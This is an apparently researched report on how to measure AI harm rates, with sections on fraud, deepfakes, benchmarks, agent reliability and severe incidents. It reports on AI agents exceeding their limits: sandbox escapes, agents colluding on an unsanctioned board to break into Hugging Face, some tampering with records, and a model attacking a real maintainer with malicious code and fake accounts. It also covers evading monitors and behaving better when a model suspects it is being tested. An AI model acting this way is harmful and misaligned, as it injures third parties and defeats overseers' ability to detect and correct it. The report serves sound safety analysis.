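These totals cover internet crime of every kind, so the larger losses may not be due to AI. AI can clone a relative's voice or write a convincing message in any language, which could increase losses, but so could a different mix of frauds or more complaints from wealthier victims. Victims often can't tell whether a machine wrote the message that fooled them. If they became better at recognising AI, a count of AI-related complaints would rise even if criminals used it no more than before.

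The surveys described earlier found that few fraud victims complain, so a public campaign that doubled the share who do would double the count even if the amount of fraud stayed the same. No one records how many fraudulent calls and messages criminals send, either. The FBI totals are evidence that online fraud is large and costly, but they can't show whether AI is making each attempt more harmful.

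### The deepfake break of March 2022

Without an official record of deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues tried to extract a trend from the AIID, whose dependence on news coverage makes that difficult. They analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 in five steps:

1. They counted the incidents in each month.
2. They estimated exposure from eight major deepfake software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They added up the projects' "stars", which users click to bookmark a project, and let each star lose half its weight after 24 months.
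3. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the number of incidents from this exposure figure and from worldwide Google searches for "deepfake", a measure of public attention.
4. They subtracted the prediction from the actual count. What remained was their measure of excess risk.
5. They used an algorithm to find dates at which the average level of excess risk changed.

Excess risk was below its long-run average for 60 months, then rose above it in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months. But the raw count was near zero until 2023, when it rose sharply.

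The later level is 0.43 standard deviations above the average, which measures risk only relative to the rest of the series. If excess risk averages zero over the whole period and 43 months average +0.43, the other 60 must average about −0.31. The estimates therefore show that the two periods differ, but not that either had a high rate of harm.

The March 2022 break came before the release of Roop and FaceFusion, the two face-swapping tools that Abraham and colleagues link it to. Both tools appeared on GitHub in 2023, so they can't have caused the break, though they may have contributed to that year's surge in the raw count.

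GitHub stars are the weakest part of the calculation. A programmer can star a project without ever making a deepfake with it. One user can make thousands of videos, and most people who use a commercial app have never visited GitHub. Stars on face-swapping projects are also of little help in estimating the use of cloned voices, which scammers use on the telephone.

Suppose, using invented figures, that stars double over some period while the number of deepfakes made grows tenfold and incidents grow fivefold. Incidents per star rise 2.5-fold, but incidents per deepfake fall by half. Deepfake production seems likely to have grown much faster than interest among programmers once simple apps became available. If so, the model's estimate of risk would rise while the risk per deepfake fell.

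The break remained when the researchers varied the 24-month half-life and several other settings, so the result does not depend on how quickly stars lose weight. But every version uses stars, so these checks don't test whether stars are a good measure of use. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their results as patterns in reporting relative to the availability of tools, not as risk adjusted for exposure.

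The adjustment for attention may remove some of the harm along with the effect of searches, because a wave of deepfake scams makes people search for the word "deepfake". Search volume also doesn't measure how hard the database's editors were looking for incidents. News coverage and the database can influence each other. A blog post on the AIID's site called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later *The Guardian* ran a headline attributing a similar claim to a "study".

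The label for the period since March 2022 is also open to dispute. Under Abraham and colleagues' six-phase scheme, it counts as "Endemic Mitigated", because excess risk was moderate and declining slightly. In the main text they use "Endemic Unmitigated" instead, which they call the more conservative choice because no outside intervention has been shown to reduce deepfake risk at a structural level.

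That reason concerns why the level changed, but the scheme is supposed to classify the level and its direction. A researcher who overrides the scheme when its result seems too comfortable loses the main benefit of having one. "Mitigated" would also mislead, because it suggests that safeguards were working. Relative to this doubtful measure of exposure, recorded incidents rose to a higher level in 2022 and have since been flat or slightly declining.

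Their evidence on interventions is mixed. Excess risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok adopted a deepfake policy in August 2020, while later international agreements and laws had no effect or preceded a rise. They conclude that platforms can suppress deepfakes and that broad agreements can't reach anonymous users. They may be right, but the AIID had almost no deepfake incidents in 2020, so a handful of cases could account for the apparent drop.

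Recorded harm from deepfakes has clearly grown since 2022. There is no credible count of deepfakes, so it is unknown whether the average deepfake has become more or less likely to hurt someone.

### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

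Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total does not show how many.

Nobody can calculate the harm per attack, because most failed attacks leave nothing to count. A firewall blocks a connection, an employee deletes an email, or an attacker's program targets a flaw that has already been patched. Even a company that logs every blocked connection can't tell whether a thousand of them came from one attacker or many, or whether AI was involved.

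Cheaper attacks make this gap more serious. Suppose that attackers made 10,000 attempts in a spring month and caused 200 breaches, then made a million attempts in an autumn month and caused 1,600 (the figures are invented, apart from the eightfold rise). The chance that an attempt succeeds would have fallen from 2 percent to 0.16 percent, which someone who tests defences might see as progress, but eight times as many organisations would have been breached.

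The number of organisations in Japan is, however, a usable denominator. It hardly changes in six months, so reported breaches per organisation also rose about eightfold. This is the risk a business owner or insurer cares about, and estimating it requires no data on failed attacks.

Some of the increase may come from faster detection, or from one breached supplier leading many of its customers to file reports. Sixteen days is a short period, so a single campaign could account for most of the reports. But these effects would have to be very large to explain an eightfold rise on their own, and the British agency saw a rise at about the same time.

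Whether harm per use of AI rose is less certain, because it depends on how many of the breaches in each period involved AI. If AI accounts for most of the increase, the rate very probably rose, since overall AI use is unlikely to have grown eightfold in half a year. Among the harms in these official records, AI-enabled breaches are the best candidate for a rising incident rate. They involve people using AI to attack others, and more reliable models may make such attacks more effective. Attacks that developers' own agents carry out during tests are a separate problem.

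### Asking people directly

Surveys avoid the main weakness of official records, which is that they depend on victims to complain. Researchers ask a sample of people whether something happened to them. Victims who told nobody can still answer yes, and people who answer no count toward the denominator. If the researchers repeat the same questions with comparable samples, a change in people's willingness to contact the police won't alter the trend.

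The Office for National Statistics used the Crime Survey for England and Wales to estimate that there were 4.2 million incidents of fraud in the year to March 2025, 31 percent more than the year before. The population grew by far less, so the risk per person rose. But the estimate covers all kinds of fraud and doesn't separate out those involving AI. Asking victims about AI would not fully solve this problem, because someone who loses money to a cloned voice may still believe that the voice was real or that a human impersonator was speaking.

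Surveys can estimate exposure even when victims can't tell that AI was involved. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating how many people are exposed to voice-clone fraud by combining census figures on age with survey data on how often people encounter scams.

Surveys need very large samples to detect changes in rare harms. If a harm affects 1 percent of people in one year and 0.5 percent in the next, researchers need about 4,700 respondents in each year to have a good chance of detecting the fall. A typical opinion poll of 1,000 people would usually miss it.

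Organisations are easier to survey about AI because they usually know when they have bought or installed it. The *AI Index Report 2026* includes a survey with the consulting firm McKinsey in which the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent, which is a rise from 2.4 to 4 percent of all organisations surveyed.

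The share of organisations with at least one AI incident stayed flat at 8 percent, while the AIID's count grew by 55 percent over the same period. The flat share is hard to reconcile with a steep general rise in danger. An organisation that uses AI in more of its work has more opportunities for something to go wrong, so one would expect the share to rise even if the risk per use stayed the same.

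The growth in repeated incidents suggests the opposite. Suppose that organisations with three to five incidents averaged four, and that all other affected organisations averaged 1.5. The average across all affected organisations would then have risen from 2.25 to 2.75 incidents, or by 22 percent. Incidents per use would have fallen by about 39 percent if AI use per organisation doubled in the same year, but risen by 11 percent if it grew by only 10 percent.

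The average rose if the extra organisations in the middle group previously had one or two incidents, but it may have fallen if some previously had more than five. The affected group is also small. If the survey covered 750 organisations (a number assumed for illustration), 8 percent would be 60. With 60 in each year, the 20-point increase could be anywhere from about 3 to 37 points after allowing for the margin of error.

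Managers can also report only the incidents they know about. A company that starts logging its AI systems' mistakes may report four incidents where it would once have reported one, while a company with no monitoring can truthfully report none. Surveys can therefore capture incidents that companies never reported to an official body, but they still miss incidents that nobody noticed.

This would be fairly easy to fix. A survey could ask the same organisations each year how many tasks they gave to AI, how they looked for errors and how many harmful ones they found. Asking how they looked for errors matters as much as the other two questions, because researchers could then compare organisations whose monitoring had not changed. For court filings, researchers could draw a random sample every quarter and check every citation in it, whether or not a judge had complained.

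## Tests repeated on successive models

Researchers who test an AI model set the tasks and grade every attempt, so they know the number of trials without having to estimate how much people used the model, and they miss few failures. If they give each new model the same tasks, a shift towards riskier uses can't distort the trend. OpenAI compared GPT-5 versions in this way on difficult conversations about self-harm.

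These tests measure how often models make mistakes, not how often those mistakes harm people. Failure rates have mostly fallen on factual questions and unsafe actions, but AI agents have improved much less at getting the same result every time.

### Wrong answers to factual questions

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently of their developers, runs a test called AA-Omniscience. According to Stanford HAI, the test has 6,000 questions in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The main score, the index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model can decline to answer, which neither raises nor lowers its score.

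The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. A rate of 59 percent therefore does not mean that 59 percent of the model's answers were false.

The spring figures below come from Stanford HAI, and the autumn figures from two Artificial Analysis articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

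| Developer | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 89% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 61% | Claude Opus 5.5: 50% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 50% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 11%; Gemini 4 Argon: 4% |

All three developers' newer models guess less often when they can't answer correctly. But the hallucination rate can move in the opposite direction from the number of wrong answers, as in this invented example:

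| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 80% |
| Declined | 20% | 5% |
| Wrong | 30% | 15% |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 75% |

The newer model gives half as many wrong answers, yet its hallucination rate is higher because it declines a smaller share of the questions it can't answer. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, the lowest rate was 1 percent, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

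For someone who relies on a chatbot's answers, wrong answers as a share of all questions matter more. Claude Fable 5.1 got 67 percent right in September and had an index of 43, so it got about 24 percent wrong. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with an index of 13. An April 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists its accuracy as 56 percent, which implies that it got roughly four in ten questions wrong. The share of wrong answers therefore fell by around 40 percent between these two leading models in less than a year.

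Newer models can improve much more on one task than on a similar one. Stanford HAI describes KaBLE, a test of 13,000 questions about the difference between knowledge and belief. When a third person held a false belief, models released after May 2024 made errors on 5 percent of questions, compared with 21 percent for older models. When the user held the false belief, the error rate fell only from 47.5 to 37.4 percent. A chatbot user with a mistaken idea about their own illness would therefore benefit much less from the newer models than the first result suggests.

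### When the questions or the models change

On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a revised version of AA-Omniscience. The company had removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. The autumn figures above date from about that time or later, so they probably come from the revised test, while the spring figures come from the original.

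Dropping easy questions lowers a model's accuracy but should barely affect its hallucination rate, which excludes questions answered correctly. Correcting faulty questions could lower the rate, because some true answers may previously have been marked wrong. Some of the fall since spring may therefore come from the revision. But the revision can hardly explain all of the fall in Google's rate from 50 to 11 percent, since OpenAI's latest model still had a rate of 59 percent.

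A change in the set of models can distort a trend even more. The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard that measures how often models add false information when they summarise news articles. Stanford HAI's previous report gave rates of 1.3 to 2.9 percent for the leaderboard's top models, and its 2026 report gave rates of 1.8 to 5.4 percent. A reader who compared the two ranges would conclude that the problem had roughly doubled.

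Stanford HAI warns that the newer results cover different models. The 2026 chart shows many small or older models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.3, and none of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. So the two ranges are not evidence that any model or developer got worse. Vectara also uses a model to grade, and a new version of that model could shift every score.

When a test changes, testers can make results comparable again by running some older models on the new version. In an invented example, a model has an error rate of 2 percent on the old test and 5 percent on the new one, and its successor has a rate of 4 percent on the new one. Without the rerun, the error rate would appear to double from 2 to 4 percent, when on the new test it fell by a fifth, from 5 to 4 percent.

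### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Most tests of AI agents run each task once and report the share that succeeded. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran each task five times. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service worker and can change bookings or issue refunds.

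The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agent's tools fail at random. They asked each agent how confident it was that it had succeeded, and used a language model to check whether the agent's actions had broken any rules.

The consistency score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

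Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in consistency. Suppose one always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 20, while the other completes every task four times out of five. Both succeed 80 percent of the time, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.36. An employer can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

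Accuracy rose quickly over the 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents that could complete a task often did not complete it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models remained sensitive to how a request was worded, although most handled tool failures well.

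Agents' stated confidence matched their average success rate better in newer models. On GAIA, however, the confidence scores became no better at separating successes from failures, and in some recent models they became worse. An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and always reports 80 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user tell which tasks failed.

Agents can fail less often even when their reliability score does not improve, because Rabanser and colleagues designed the score to be independent of accuracy. If an agent's success rate rises from 60 to 80 percent, it fails half as often, whatever happens to its consistency. The lack of progress on reliability still matters because people catch fewer mistakes when they can't predict where they will occur.

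Rabanser and colleagues' closest measure to an incident rate is how often agents broke rules on τ-bench, for example by changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check. The newest models broke rules markedly less often than earlier ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The researchers left this measure out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure, so that score does not reflect the paper's most encouraging safety result.

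That result comes from only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues excluded the other 24 because earlier research had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Faulty tasks can make progress look smaller than it is. If 10 percent of tasks are impossible to pass and an agent's failure rate on the rest falls from 10 to 1 percent, its measured failure rate falls only from 19 to about 11 percent.

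More recent tests suggest that consistency now varies a good deal among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) runs each model three times on 161 questions about scientific images. Gemini 4 Carbon led, answering 103 (64 percent) correctly every time. Models answered similar numbers of questions correctly at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. The test compares models at one date, so it does not show that consistency is improving.

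Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get an easy question right every time they are asked it. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best score was 92.4 percent. Such scores can make a model look more error-prone than it is in a single use. A model that gets one answer in 1,000 wrong has only about a 90 percent chance of answering the same question correctly 100 times in a row.

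### Unsafe actions in a weakened sandbox

A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment where an agent can work without affecting anything outside it. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and recorded how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026) covers the results in the news report *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

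| Model | Released | Scenarios with such an action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 3.1% |

The rate fell almost thirteenfold in the five months between Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. On the steepest of the typical industrial learning curves described earlier, a fall that large would take about six doublings of experience. The drop therefore looks more like the result of a targeted repair than of gradual learning.

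The difference between the last two models would amount to two cases in 1,000 scenarios, which is too small to mean much. Even if the rates are equal, Mythos 5.2 could be more dangerous because it is more capable and could do more damage on the rare occasions when it leaves the sandbox. Pogorelec reports that it rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5.

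Other behaviour has not improved with every release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the model did slightly worse on behaviour tests than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Three months later, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it had the information to recognise as false. Liu and colleagues found that a late-2025 OpenAI model invented more of its legal citations than a mid-2024 one.

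Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model improved on most measures of alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits its developer's intentions). But Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk as higher than that of previous Sonnet models, though very low. A model can fail less often on each test and still pose a greater overall risk if it can do more.

Comparisons between developers are harder because few publish results on the same safety tests. Stanford HAI looked for seven leading models' results on nine safety tests and found that only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. So outsiders can't tell whether other companies' models improved as much as Anthropic's on the sandbox test.

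### From a failure rate to a number of failures

Total failures can rise even as the failure rate falls, as with crash reports for driverless cars. Hypothetically, if an agent's failure rate fell tenfold while people gave it twenty times as many tasks, the number of failures would double. If use doubled every six months, it would grow twentyfold in a little over two years.

Longer tasks can cancel an improvement too. An agent that has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious mistake at each step will make at least one in about 10 percent of 100-step tasks. If its successor is ten times as reliable at each step but people give it 1,000-step tasks, it will also go wrong in about 10 percent of them. A test with a fixed set of short tasks would show a tenfold improvement, even though the share of users' tasks that go wrong would stay the same. Users would still get ten times as much work done per mistake.

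### How well the results apply to real use

Tests become less useful for tracking progress as models improve, because scores near the maximum leave almost no room to show further gains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9 percent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists 14 "legacy" tests, including some that were standard measures of progress in 2025.

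A model that passes 300 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 1 percent. At that rate, a product that handles a million tasks a day would fail 10,000 times a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure, so ordinary tests can't establish that a model is safe enough for very heavy use.

Public questions create a different problem. They can end up in training data, or an agent can look up the answers online, and the model's score then rises without any improvement on new questions. Testers increasingly keep questions secret to prevent this, and 60 percent of Artificial Analysis's main index now relies on private questions or answers. Developers can also train against a known type of failure. If Anthropic reduced sandbox violations mainly in situations like those it tests, the rate in unfamiliar situations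 may have fallen much less. Waymo's freeway repairs showed that a fault can return in slightly different conditions.

The most serious reason to doubt the trend in unsafe actions is that models increasingly mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. Anthropic found significantly more of this in Sonnet 5 than in the previous Sonnet, and more in Mythos 5.2 than in other recent Claude models. It acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases.

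If models behave better when they treat a situation as a test, growing awareness can look like growing safety. In this invented example, the two models behave identically in each situation:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios the model treats as a test | 50% | 95% |
| Unsafe actions in those scenarios | 2% | 2% |
| Unsafe actions in the other scenarios | 20% | 20% |
| Measured rate of unsafe actions | 11% | 2.9% |

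The measured rate falls by almost three-quarters, but in real use both models would act unsafely up to 20 percent of the time. Anthropic's figures don't rule out a large effect of this kind. If Mythos 5.2 had also considered the possibility of a test in 96 percent of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, and every unsafe action had come from the other 4 percent, its rate of unsafe action in that 4 percent would have been about 78 percent. This is the worst case consistent with the figures, but it is not likely, because a model can mention that it may be in a test and still act unsafely.

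Monitoring of actual use is the best check on this. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 took a group of unwanted actions, all aimed at completing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 3 percent of sandbox scenarios, because the two cover different behaviour and use different units. If an agent produced 300 completions during one long task, 0.01 percent of completions could mean up to 3 percent of tasks. Anthropic could make the comparison much more useful by publishing the rate per task for each new model.

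Real users also bring tasks that no tester chose, and some users try to defeat the safeguards. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" on the safety test AILuminate under normal conditions, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to get around its safeguards. If the share of hostile users grows, harm per use can rise even while results for ordinary users stay the same or improve. Some agents have also caused real incidents during tests by attacking outside systems.

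## Investigations of single severe incidents

Average incident rates are a poor guide to very rare, very large harms, because most records don't contain any. A product could handle a billion tasks with a low and falling incident rate, then do more damage in one day than in all its earlier years. The best evidence about such harms often comes from a detailed investigation of one event. Investigators examined two such events from July 2026, in which AI agents attacked real targets during security tests.

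### What a clean record rules out

If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each use has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of *n* uses without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* uses would be more than 95 percent.

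| Uses without a disaster | Upper bound on the rate | Disasters in the next 10 billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 per million | 30,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 per billion | 30 |

A billion uses without a disaster do not rule out a rate of three disasters per billion uses. If each disaster cost $10 billion (an invented figure), disasters at that rate would cost an average of $30 per use. Small mistakes that cost $100 each and happened once in 10,000 uses would cost an average of one cent per use.

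The risk can be much lower than the upper bound. After only a million uses, the bound would be $30,000 per use, which nobody would believe of an ordinary chatbot. People reject such a figure because they know how the product works and what it can access, not because of its record.

The rule also assumes that every trial carries the same risk and that trials don't affect one another. Neither is true of most AI products. If a product reaches a billion uses over ten successive models, the newest model may account for only 100 million of them. The upper bound on its own incident rate is then 30 per billion, and it may have abilities that the earlier models lacked.

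Failures can be linked because copies of a model share the same flaws, often run on the same computers and face the same attackers. Suppose a million uses are spread evenly over 100 days, and a disaster depends on conditions shared by every use on a given day. The million uses then count as only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the chance of a disaster is about 3 percent per day.

### How one event can outweigh thousands

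In September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a Taiwanese romance-scam syndicate that used AI to change its members' voices and defrauded over 20,000 people of more than NT$900 million. This single entry had more victims than the monitor had entries (about 17,048).

A single severe incident can also make total harm rise while the number of incidents falls. Suppose AI causes 10,000 incidents in one year, each costing $1,000, and the next year causes 5,000 such incidents plus one that costs $1 billion. The number of incidents falls by about half, but total harm grows about a hundredfold, from $10 million to $1.005 billion.

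If an event of that size happens once every 20 years on average, it costs $50 million a year in the long run, ten times as much as the 5,000 small incidents. But about 60 percent of decades would have no such event, and an analyst who measured average harm in one of those decades would miss most of the risk.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could break into software. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour.

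METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack. Many agents on the board had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. They seemed to join the attack mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal answers.

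The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of them already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained it.

The failures of these 700 agents were not independent. One agent hesitated because the target was outside its task, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. Other agents refused to take part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so an analyst could count the same event as 700 failures among tens of thousands of runs, 700 among the 1,200 agents on the board, or a single failure of one evaluation.

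OpenAI identified four patterns behind the attack: cheating for a better score, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

OpenAI also missed early warnings. In late May, one of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. The company already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these evaluations.

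After the incident, OpenAI paused part of its training of new models, isolated its test environments more strictly and required monitoring of tests involving its most capable models. When a severe alert comes in, staff should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so a test on the same incident probably overstates how well the monitor would detect an unfamiliar one.

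The independent investigation does not show whether these changes are adequate, because the team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the planned fixes (Greenblatt, 2026). The investigation also covered only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the agents' later break-in to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

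OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That result compares settings, not older and newer models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra, the next model, made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The tests were simulations with some safeguards switched off, so they don't show how often Astra would do this for ordinary users.

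### The attack on a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had its own incident in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

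The software developer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and missing safeguards. According to The Record, the institute also accepted that its choices had partly enabled them. But the test conditions explain how the model could reach a real target better than they explain why it attacked one.

During the test, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as fictional. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They resumed the task in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

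Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. It stopped in most samples only after they explicitly instructed it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25.

The researchers also listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument that the model used about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest mistakes would probably point in both directions, so this supports the researchers' view that the model was finding reasons to continue. If they are right, giving a model better information about its targets will not be enough to prevent such attacks.

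The institute has since improved the security and monitoring of its tests, and no longer provides internet access by default in this kind of testing. These changes should make it harder for a model to reach a real target, whether or not the model itself has improved.

Anthropic's newer models did better, but it is uncertain by how much. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 still often attacked in situations where they wrote that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. In a simulation that Anthropic based on a separate incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's sandbox results also show improvement.

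Simulations can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that correctly identifies its target as simulated may attack it because the attack would do no real harm. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

### What a case can establish

A single case can prove that a failure is possible and also reveal a gap in testing. Anthropic says its tests before release did not predict misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

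Causes take longer to establish. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three other incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during misconfigured tests. It called them closer to operational failures because the models had described the internet as simulated. It then replayed the incidents with altered evidence. By September it had concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness also contributed, but it could not find a single root cause in the models' training.

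Replaying a case can also show whether a fix would have worked. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led that monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

A case report cannot establish how often such failures happen. Anthropic looked for more cases by searching first about 141,000 transcripts and then about 481 million. It found a fourth incident that the first search had missed, but nothing else as severe. If each run counts as one transcript, its figures give very different rates:

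| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| All four incidents (7 runs) among 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |
| The first three incidents (6 runs) among 141,000 security tests where Claude may have had internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| Harmful actions by Mythos 5 in a simulation of its incident | about 80% |

The first rate is very low because the model had little opportunity to attack anyone in most of those transcripts, while the last is high because Anthropic recreated the conditions of a known failure. None of them measures the rate in ordinary use, where Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely because users are not asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

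The British figure of 9 runs in 43, or 21 percent, has the same limitation. Its margin of error runs from about 11 to 35 percent, and it applies to one model tested with internet access and no cybersecurity safeguards.

Even with a perfect measure of exposure, a single event provides little information about frequency. If one disaster occurs in a billion independent uses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 per billion.

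Investigators can also study only the incidents that somebody notices. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security staff spotted unusual data transfers, and OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack through a security alert. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

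### Which severe incidents companies must report

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some AI companies to report severe incidents. Mengesha and colleagues call these duties narrow and fragmented.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, certain security breaches and loss of control | January 2026 |
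| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Broadly similar events | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Originally August 2026 |

The last date is less certain than the others because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028.

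SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law's loss-of-control category requires death or injury, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would not qualify. Another category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether this would include agents that tried to tamper with their own records, as some did in the Hugging Face case.

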